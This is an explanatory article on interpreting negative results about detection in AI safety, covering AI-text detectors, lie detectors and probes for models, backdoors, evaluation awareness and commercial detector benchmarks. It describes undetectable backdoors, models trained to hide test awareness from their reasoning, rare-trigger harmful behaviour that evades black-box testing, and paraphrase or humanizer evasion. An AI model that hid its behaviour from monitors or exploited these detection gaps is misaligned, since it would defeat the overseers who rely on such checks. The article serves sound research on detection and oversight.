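# How to weigh and report negative results about detection in AI safety

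## What does a negative result about detection claim?

In AI safety, detection means finding out whether a text, a model or a model's internal activity has a property that isn't obvious. A teacher may want to know whether an AI wrote an essay. A developer may want to know whether a model is lying, has a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present), or recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A detector is any procedure that takes the text, model or internal activity and gives an answer. A negative result is a finding that a detector, a class of detectors or every possible detector fails to reveal the property reliably. These results matter in practice because a school or an AI company that cannot detect a problem has to guard against it by other means.

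Negative results about detection differ a good deal in what they claim, though short summaries of them tend to sound alike: nobody can reliably detect AI text, lie detectors for models fail, no method can tell whether a model knows it is being tested. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector of AI text can perform, including detectors nobody has built. The limit is severe only where human and AI writing closely resemble each other. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that one way of building lie detectors worked on familiar kinds of lie but poorly on new kinds, while simply prompting a much larger model to judge transcripts worked almost perfectly. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues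 (2026) tried three families of methods on a single model, and none reliably picked out the prompts the model had recognised as tests.

Research on detection often uses probes and model organisms. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. They usually fit the probe on activations from labeled examples, then check it on examples not used in the fitting. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property, such as a hidden goal or a habit of lying, so that they can test methods for finding it. It is meant to supply ground truth, meaning labels that show independently of the detector whether the property is present.

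### Five strengths of claim

A researcher who reports that detection fails may be making any of five claims:

1. One detector failed. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark of text detectors, found that one called BERT-Defense caught under 3% of AI text when they allowed it to flag 1% of human text by mistake.
2. Every detector that the researchers tried failed. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes and two other families of methods, and the best median score was 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
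3. No detector of a given class can work. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved that an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk from behaviour whose trigger hardly ever turns up in testing.
4. No efficient detector can work if an assumption holds. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find, provided certain mathematical problems are hard.
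5. No detector at all can work on this evidence. If a person and an AI are equally likely to write every possible sentence, then a sentence by itself holds no clue to its author, a case that Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through.

Experiments can show that one detector failed, or that every detector tried failed, but a new method can overturn any broader conclusion drawn from these failures. The failures are stronger evidence against untried methods if the researchers tried many different methods and the study had high statistical power, meaning a high chance of finding a signal of a stated size if the signal exists.

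The three remaining claims need proofs, and a proved limit applies only where its assumptions hold. An evaluator can avoid Srivastava's limit by examining the model's internals as well as its outputs. The backdoor result is a conditional impossibility result, because it would lose its support if someone found an efficient solution to the relevant mathematical problems. A limit on what a detector can learn from one sentence need not hold for a hundred sentences. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that even a small difference between human and machine writing becomes easier to detect as a detector sees more samples from the same source.

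The list is not strictly ordered by strength. A proof about one class of detectors may need no unproved assumption, whereas a conditional proof covers every efficient detector, but its conclusion could fail if its assumption is false. The boundary between "no detector of this class" and "no detector on this evidence" also depends on how the result is described. Srivastava's limit on evaluators who sample test inputs holds however much computing power they have, so nobody who sees only those outputs can get around it, but for someone with access to the model's internals it limits only one class of method.

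A class can also consist of detectors that work the same way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines a technique that trains a probe without labels, requiring only that its answers be confident and that the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation add up to one. The paper proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these requirements as well as the model's knowledge can. This removes the reason for trusting the technique, which was that almost nothing except knowledge would meet them. In one experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes had learned to sort the prompts by the added word. The proof doesn't rule out that the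 technique sometimes finds knowledge, and the same method scored well on the ordinary prompts.

Some negative claims are about the state of the evidence and fall outside the five. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may not qualify, and neither may one that has only learned a reflex. Without such examples, nobody can properly test a deception detector. A low score may be due to bad labels as easily as to a bad detector, and high scores are doubtful for the same reason.

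### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. The true positive rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review of lie detector tests on people, explains that with a test of fixed accuracy, the only way to make one kind of error rarer is to make the other more common.

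To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), another benchmark for text detectors, points out that the measure is flawed because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates that no user would accept.

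A calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose that the scores of real and innocent cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the simple model that the National Research Council used for its own illustrations. Each AUROC then corresponds to one true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

| AUROC | Real cases caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
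| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

Real detectors depart from the bell-curve model, some of them widely, but the pattern is a useful warning. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on and 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Under the bell-curve model, even an AUROC of 0.75 would mean catching about one lie in twelve at a 1% false positive rate.

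A high AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a study of text detectors on unfamiliar material, describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.995 on a new collection of texts, meaning it almost always ranked AI texts above human ones. But its scores had shifted as a whole, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 worked badly and a new one was needed. A report that gave only the results at 0.5 would have made a nearly perfect ranking look like a failure. *SENTRA* (2025), a paper by the developers of a text detector, describes one remedy, which is to choose a tolerable false positive rate and then find the matching threshold on web pages from before the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because very little of that material can be AI-written.

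"Reliable" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a use and a tolerable error rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of lie detectors from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates two hopes. The weak hope is that a lie detector gives useful hints alongside other auditing tools, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that it supports confident statements about what a model believes, for example that with at least 95% probability the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A safety argument could rest on such a statement. From one set of experiments, the paper concludes that the strong hope is well out of reach and that the weak one remains plausible. Whether the study is reported as a negative result therefore depends on which half of that conclusion is quoted.

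### Why the base rate matters

True and false positive rates describe how a detector behaves when the answer is already known. A user faces the opposite problem: given a flag, how likely is it to be right? That depends on the base rate, which is how common the property is in the population under examination. If b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

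Take a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and give it 10,000 essays of which 2% are AI-written. It flags 180 of the 200 AI essays. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 human ones. Of 278 flags, 180 are right, or 65%, and roughly one accused student in three is innocent. The same detector gives very different results in other populations:

| Base rate | AI essays among 10,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
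|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |

This arithmetic also applies to a detector that displays "98% AI-generated". As Schnell points out, the figure may be a rescaled score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. It can be the probability that an AI wrote the essay only if it accounts for how common AI essays are where the detector is used.

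Lie detection raised the same problem before AI did. The National Research Council considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than it thought polygraphs could achieve in the field, and a threshold that catches 80% of liars. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, the test would catch 16 of them and wrongly implicate about 1,600 other employees. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, most of those who failed a test of the same accuracy would be guilty. Over the ranges the council examined, the base rate mattered more than the threshold or the test's accuracy, and the council concluded that each application needs its own evaluation.

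A detector too weak to support accusations can still serve other purposes. Suppose an editor wants to know only what share of the 10,000 essays is AI-written, and knows both error rates exactly. The detector flags 2.78% of the essays. The editor subtracts the 1% it would flag if every essay were human-written, then divides by 0.89, the difference between the rates at which it flags AI and human essays. The result is 2%, which is the correct share, though the editor still can't say with confidence which essays are AI-written.

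### Average case, worst case and evasion

A claim about detection can describe average-case performance, over typical cases, or worst-case performance, in the least favourable case that could arise. A detector can do well on average and still be useless in the worst case, so an encouraging benchmark and an impossibility proof may both be correct.

Srivastava's theorem is a worst-case result. Suppose a model does harm whenever its input contains a certain trigger and never otherwise, and the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of the inputs in real use. An evaluator who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of never encountering the trigger, in which case the model's outputs look exactly like those of a safe model. The true risk is 0.5 for the dangerous model and zero for the safe one, and the theorem implies that any method of estimating it from those tests will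 be off by at least 0.11 on average for one of the two. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. Access to the model's internals can remove the difficulty, but Srivastava's proof of this also assumes that the evaluator has samples from real use and a probe that responds to the trigger better than chance. The theorem does not establish how many actual models behave like the dangerous one.

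Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a skilled adversary can build some backdoors that defeat every efficient detector. This is narrower than their statement that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Cruder backdoors may well be visible, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing defences would probably expose one planted by tampering with the training data. They also use "worst-case" and "average-case" in a second sense, to describe their assumptions. One construction assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Another assumes that a problem about graphs is hard in the average case, meaning that efficient algorithms fail even on typical random instances. For any given problem, the average-case assumption is stronger.

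An average holds only for the population it was measured on. Perrone and Romano took 1,800 human texts and had AI models either write new texts or rewrite the human ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two best detectors caught 91% and 94% of the text that AI had written directly, but only 31% and 15% of the human text that AI had rewritten. The rewriting was not intended to fool a detector, and many people now ask a model to polish their drafts. The low figures count as failure only if the user wants to treat a polished human draft as AI text.

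The source of a text or signal may also try to evade the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second AI model repeatedly paraphrase AI text that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. For passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detector's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. A high score on sources that aren't trying to evade a detector is therefore weak evidence that it will catch sources that are. The National Research Council restricted its favourable judgement of polygraphs in criminal investigations to people untrained in countermeasures, and Cooney and colleagues state that their experiments put no pressure on models to evade the detectors.

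A negative result is more damaging to a detection method when the source isn't trying to evade detection, because an attacker would only make detection harder. Donnelly and colleagues found that methods that read a model's activations were unreliable even under easy conditions. They had trained the model to keep quiet about tests in its written reasoning, but not to hide anything from these methods, and it relied on conspicuous cues such as the format of exam questions.

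## Did a 2023 proof show that AI text cannot be detected?

The 2023 proof by Sadasivan and colleagues is sound, but the limit it sets on detection depends on how much human and AI writing differ, which the proof does not specify. To conclude that AI text cannot be detected, one must also predict that this difference will shrink towards zero as models improve, and the evidence for that prediction is mixed.

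### The theorem

The theorem treats human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these distributions are. It equals half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between each text's two probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

The proof uses an equivalent definition, in which TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. Suppose only three texts were possible, and people wrote them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time while a model wrote them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. No set gives a larger difference than the third text alone, which makes up 40% of the model's output and 20% of people's, so TV is 0.2.

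A detector with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of texts, so its true and false positive rates are the chances that an AI text and a human text fall in that set. The gap between the two rates therefore cannot exceed TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

The limit on AUROC follows by geometry, since AUROC is the area under the curve of true against false positive rates. In a square with sides of length 1, that curve has to stay on or below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The part of the square above that line is a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. The rest of the square is the largest possible AUROC:

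AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Schnell gives a related limit for a case where half of the texts are AI-written. The best strategy is to name the likelier source of each text, and it fails whenever the less likely source was the real one. Its average error is (1 − TV)/2, and no detector can do better. The table shows what the three limits mean in practice:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible average error |
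|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

A user who wants to catch 90% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues stress that this is demanding, because an overlap of just over 11% between the distributions rules out that level of accuracy.

Even the best possible detector may fall short of these limits. In the three-text example, the limit on AUROC is 0.68, but the best possible detector scores 0.63. Nobody can derive a tighter limit from TV alone, however, because the researchers also prove that for any human distribution there is some AI distribution for which a detector reaches the limit exactly.

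The theorem also lets us infer a minimum TV from a detector's success. In Perrone and Romano's benchmark, for example, the best true positive rate of 94% at a 1% false positive rate implies that TV between the human texts and those that AI had written directly was at least 0.93, apart from sampling error. We can't infer a maximum TV from a detector's failure. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that when a classifier scores close to 50%, TV may be small or the classifier may be poor.

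### The version for pseudorandom text

To generate text, computers usually expand a short random seed into a long series of numbers that only looks random. With a 256-bit seed, a model can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different texts from a given prompt, a tiny fraction of all possible 300-token texts. Someone with unlimited computing power could list them all and check whether a suspect text was among them. The true TV could therefore be close to 1 even if the model's underlying probabilities matched human writing perfectly.

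Sadasivan and colleagues close this loophole by considering only detectors that run in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for a feasible computation. Suppose that no polynomial-time procedure can distinguish the generator's numbers from truly random ones with an advantage greater than a small ε. Then a feasible detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV + ε, where TV is the distance for a truly random version of the model. With a good generator, ε is negligible, so the limit hardly changes. Unlike the original theorem, this is a conditional impossibility result, because it assumes that such generators exist.

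### Is the difference shrinking?

The 2023 version of the paper concluded that against a sufficiently advanced language model, even the best detector would do only slightly better than guessing. This follows from the theorem only if more advanced models have a smaller TV, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe as an assumption. They supported it with two kinds of experiment.

One experiment used an artificial language simple enough for the researchers to calculate TV exactly. Its texts were three tokens long, and a random table determined how likely each token was to follow another. They trained small neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 samples, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution.

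The other experiment used real text. There are too many possible passages to estimate the probability of each, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with the name of its group. They then compared how often each sequence of groups appeared in WebText, a collection of web pages, and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated TV fell as model size increased, for every sequence length they tried.

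This is weak support for a forecast about modern models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the four models differ mainly in size. Sorting tokens into five groups also discards nearly everything a detector might use, such as a preference for one word over another in the same group. Merging tokens can lower TV but never raise it, so the estimates are lower bounds, and a falling lower bound doesn't show that TV itself fell. An earlier version of the paper estimated TV for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on passages of 25 to 100 tokens, but those estimates were also lower bounds, and one model, Babbage, didn't follow the trend.

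We can also expect TV to fall on theoretical grounds, because language models learn by imitating human text. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, uses this premise in a mathematical argument and calls perfect detection mathematically impossible. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, which training on human text reduces. TV is at most the square root of half this divergence, so if the divergence goes to zero, TV does too.

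This argument guarantees nothing unless the imitation is extremely accurate. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, it needs a divergence of no more than 0.02 over the whole passage. Because that divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, the average in a 300-token passage must be below about 0.00007 per token. "Perfect" detection is also a very high standard. As Schnell explains, it requires that no text could come from both sources, so even overlap too small to trouble a user rules it out.

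Imitation is also only the first stage in making a chatbot. Companies then train the resulting base model to follow instructions, which changes how it writes. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often judged text from base models to be overwhelmingly human. The detectors did not make this mistake with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. If detectors rely on traces of instruction tuning, a more capable chatbot is not necessarily harder to detect.

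*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) complicates that explanation. In four comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version, it found no significant difference in how far each one's style departed from human writing. Both findings could be right, since commercial detectors may use features that the study did not measure.

Studies disagree about whether text from newer models is harder to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of human and AI text, one detector did better on text from more recent models and another showed no significant trend. The researchers think the improvement arose mainly because the detectors' training data covered few of the older, smaller models. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that text from newer models was modestly harder to detect. Middle-generation language models acting as detectors were about 62% accurate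 on texts from their own and the previous generation, but 58% accurate on texts from the newest one. However, newer models were also better detectors. Neither study measured TV, since a detector's score depends on the detector as well as on the text.

The difference shrinks more clearly when someone tries to shrink it. *When Detection Fails* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on human social media posts, and tested its output with idealised detectors trained on the same kind of data they had to judge. These detectors identified posts from ordinary models perfectly, but their accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points lower on the most evasive fine-tuned model. Human judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

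In the 2023 version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues accepted that ordinary training methods might keep TV high. They focused their case on people who want to evade detection, and argued that better language models will make evasion easier. This narrower forecast is better supported than one about everything chatbots write.

### What more text can do

A small total variation distance (TV) limits how reliably a detector can classify one text, but someone investigating a suspected bot on social media may have hundreds of its posts. Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the theorem but replied that detection becomes reliable with enough independent texts whenever TV is above zero.

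Their proof relies on counting. By the definition of TV, there is some set of texts into which AI texts fall more often than human texts, by a margin of exactly TV. The detector counts how many of its n texts fall in the set, and checks whether the count is above or below the midpoint between what it would expect from a person and from the AI. The chance of error in either case is at most e^(−n × TV²/2), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. From this the researchers derive the number of texts needed for a given AUROC:

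n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − AUROC)).

If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 on a single text. According to the formula, 300 texts are enough for an AUROC of 0.9, and 530 for 0.99. Halving TV to 0.05 quadruples these numbers, to about 1,200 and 2,100.

The paper presents the formula as the number of texts a detector needs, but the proof is about how many are sufficient, and fewer may be enough. The derivation also assumes that the best detector always reaches the ceiling on AUROC, which the three-text example shows is false. If we instead use the lowest AUROC the best detector could have for a given TV, the same steps give about 460 texts for an AUROC of 0.9 and 920 for 0.99. The number still grows as 1/TV².

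The number of texts a detector needs depends on the kind of difference it has to find. Suppose 10% of a model's texts contain a phrase no person would write, and the rest are just like human texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the model's texts and human texts is then 0.1, and 22 texts are enough to identify the model 90% of the time with no false positives. Suppose instead that the only difference is an ordinary phrase that appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones. TV is still 0.1, but identifying the model 90% of the time at a 1% false positive rate takes about 320 texts.

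Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real passages. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. An increase fits the theory, but its size is surprising, because in the bell-curve model a second independent passage would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81. Something else in the set-up probably contributed.

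Schnell sees no contradiction between the two theorems. One gives the limit for a fixed body of evidence, and the other describes how that limit rises as evidence accumulates. A TV figure therefore means little without the length of text it refers to. The TV between whole essays is at least as large as the TV between their opening sentences, because the essay includes the sentence. But Schnell notes that this doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero as texts get longer. That depends on whether the later sentences add new evidence.

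### One student essay

A teacher usually has one essay from each student, and Sadasivan and colleagues objected that nobody can expect a student to submit several versions. A detector could instead treat each sentence of the essay as a separate sample. A 1,000-word essay has perhaps fifty sentences. If TV between individual sentences is 0.1, the difference is the 55-to-45 kind, and the sentences are independent, the detector would catch only about 18% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate.

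The sentences in an essay are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and an author. A detector that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others for the same reason. If a student's writing is unusually uniform, fifty sentences might all look slightly machine-made, and a detector that counted each as separate evidence would wrongly become more confident that the essay was AI-written.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples. They measure dependence with a number ρ, which runs from 0 for independent samples to 1 for samples whose expected content follows entirely from what came before. They conclude that detection remains possible whenever TV is above zero, but their proof requires weak dependence. If TV is 0.1 and all the sentences belong to one topic, the bound guarantees success only when ρ is below about 0.05. With stronger dependence, the proof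 gives no guarantee no matter how many sentences the essay has, though a detector might still succeed.

Many texts also mix human and AI writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) adapts the counting proof to AI text that partly resembles human writing. If half of the text is human-like, the effective TV is halved and a detector needs about four times as much text, so the earlier example would require about 1,200 samples instead of 300.

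Schnell points out that a teacher can also get more evidence by questioning the student, choosing each question in light of the previous answer. The limit of (1 − TV)/2 still applies, but TV is now the distance between the conversations that the two possible sources would produce. Good questions can make that distance much larger than the distance between finished essays.

### Many kinds of human writer

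Both theorems assume one human distribution and one AI distribution. Schnell argues that no single distribution of human writing exists. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language write very differently, and AI output varies with the model version, the instructions and later editing. A general-purpose detector has to separate two families of distributions, both of which change over time. A large total variation distance between one human group's writing and one model's output shows little about other pairs.

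Garland applies the original theorem's inequality to a university, one student at a time. Each student's writing has its own distribution, which the examiner doesn't know. If that distribution is within a distance δ of the AI's, the detector's false positive rate for that student is at least its true positive rate minus δ.

Suppose that the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of the AI's, and that a detector catches 80% of AI essays. Each honest essay by these students then has at least a 75% chance of drawing a false accusation. Averaged over all students, the false positive rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. If a university instead requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

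These figures are illustrations, and Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured how many students write this much like an AI. A university can use the same inequality to calculate an upper limit on the number. If a detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones overall, at most 1.3% of students can be within 0.05 of the AI. A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% can still have a very high rate for a small group, so Garland recommends measuring false positives separately for different groups of students.

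Garland describes the diversity of students as a source of difficulty that doesn't depend on how good AI models are. This is true in that the problem can exist even if models never improve. But its size depends on how closely the AI's writing resembles that of particular students, which can change with each new model.

Diversity can also help detection. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that human writing varies so much that it is hard for any model to match its distribution exactly. Even a model that matched the average of all students' writing could differ from each student's. An examiner with reliable samples of a student's earlier work could compare the essay with those, because the model's writing differs from an individual student's, on average, at least as much as it differs from the whole group's.

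### Rewriting towards a human target

The theorem on multiple samples assumes that a gap remains between human and AI writing. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, study someone who tries to remove that gap by repeatedly rewriting AI text to resemble samples of human writing. They model the rewriting as a random walk among texts that express the same content. They prove that, under certain conditions, the upper limit on the original AI text's influence falls by a fixed proportion with each step.

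The remaining error comes from the limited number of human samples and is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If rewriting works this well, a detector that relies on collecting more text is at a disadvantage, because each halving of TV can quadruple the amount of text it needs.

The conditions are restrictive. Rewriting must be able to reach every acceptable version of the text without getting stuck, and it must keep the sentences in the same order. The main result also assumes that a single number, the same for every topic, describes how human writers choose among the acceptable versions. Ponde and colleagues prove another result without this assumption, but it requires more human samples as the number of acceptable versions grows. Ten sentences with five possible phrasings each give almost ten million versions. Convergence can also slow as texts get longer. The paper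 is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how close real rewriting tools come to the human distribution.

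## How accurate did AI text detectors turn out to be?

AI text detectors were poor in 2023, but by 2025 the best commercial ones caught nearly everything a chatbot wrote in response to a plain request, and in most tests they flagged less than 1% of human writing. They are much less useful for text that a person and an AI wrote together, and at least one evasion tool defeats them almost completely. The failures of the 2023 detectors had seemed to confirm that AI text could not be detected.

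### The failures of 2023

OpenAI released a detector in early 2023 and withdrew it that July. According to StartWebTools' *How Good Are AI Detection Tools*, it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If one essay in ten were AI-written, about three in four of the essays it flagged would be human-written. Science Surf's *No way to recognize AI generated text* quotes advice from OpenAI, which said that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and that students could evade detectors with small edits.

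Other developers' tools did little better. Garland cites a 2023 study in which Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, none of which reached 80% accuracy.

The best-known result from that year is about people writing in a second language. As Schnell recounts, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave seven widely used detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18, so even a teacher who waited for all seven to agree would have accused a fifth of the writers.

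Liang and colleagues then had an AI model improve the essays' word choice, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. A detector that picked up real traces of AI should have flagged more of the essays after this edit. These detectors were probably responding to plain, predictable vocabulary, which is common both in AI text and in the writing of language learners.

Garland takes the 61.3% figure as a sign that many second-language writers produce text close to an AI's. But the figure may only mean that the detectors were crude. Schnell warns that the findings apply to the detectors and models of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

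### The Chicago benchmark

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, reported a much more favourable result in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (August 2025). They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and a free one, based on the language model RoBERTa, that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2.

The researchers collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, they asked GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write one on the same topic and of similar length. They later ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text so that detectors will classify it as human writing.

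| Detector | Human text flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed at a threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 15–95% |

The ranges in the third column cover the four AI models, and those in the last column cover every combination of model and type of text. At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa missed little AI text only because it flagged almost everything. Someone who had tested only RoBERTa could have reported in 2025 that detecting AI text was still hopeless.

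Originality.ai missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4, but the problem was its threshold more than its ability to tell AI text from human text. It ranked the model's novel excerpts above human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999. AI-written novels often scored low, but human ones scored even lower.

Jabarian and Imas also reported results at the threshold that gave each detector the widest gap between its true and false positive rates. They chose a separate threshold for each type of text, using the same passages they then used to measure errors. This makes all the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice, because a user can't tune a threshold on texts whose authorship is still in question. Pangram's tuned thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, so its results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are better evidence of what a user could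 expect.

The detectors were more accurate on longer texts. With tuned thresholds, Pangram made no mistakes on novel excerpts and résumés, which averaged roughly 800 to 1,000 words. On restaurant reviews of about 130 words, it wrongly flagged 0.75% of those written by humans and missed up to 2% of those written by AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and missed up to 7% of AI-written restaurant reviews.

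The researchers also looked separately at passages of under 50 words. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews. It missed 22% of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those two miss rates probably rest on only nine passages, since every detector's miss rates for very short news items are multiples of one ninth. GPTZero also missed up to 20% of short reviews, in larger samples.

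Jabarian and Imas received funding from two University of Chicago centres and from Google's cloud research programme, and declared no financial conflicts of interest. Google made one of the four models that wrote the AI passages. Pangram now advertises the study's findings in its *Case Studies*.

### What a policy cap measures

Detectors' scores are hard to compare because a 0.5 from one company may not mean the same as a 0.5 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that a user will accept. The user finds the threshold that keeps each detector within the cap on texts known to be human-written, much as SENTRA's developers did, and then compares how much AI text each detector misses at its threshold.

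With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of AI text, depending on the model that wrote it. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, RoBERTa missed more than 99%, and GPTZero missed all of it. Jabarian and Imas concluded that only Pangram could meet such a strict cap without losing its ability to catch AI text.

GPTZero caught no AI text when false positives were capped at 0.5%, but it missed only 0.2% to 2.9% with a cap of 1%. The difference came from about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.7%), which scored so high that GPTZero flagged them at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It could therefore meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

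A test with 1,992 human passages is too small to confirm that a detector meets the study's strictest cap on false positives, 0.01%, because one wrongly flagged passage is already 0.05%. The 0.5% cap corresponds to only about ten passages. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten errors in 1,992 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.25% to 0.9%, so a detector with a threshold chosen to meet the cap could still exceed it on new texts. The evidence for Pangram is stronger, because it flagged none of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5. That implies a true rate below about 0.15% for writing of the same kind.

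### Newer models and imitation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tested them on 495 human passages of about 500 words, from before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), of which 16 were fiction.

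The detectors caught nearly all of the 297 passages that the models wrote from a request of a few words, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

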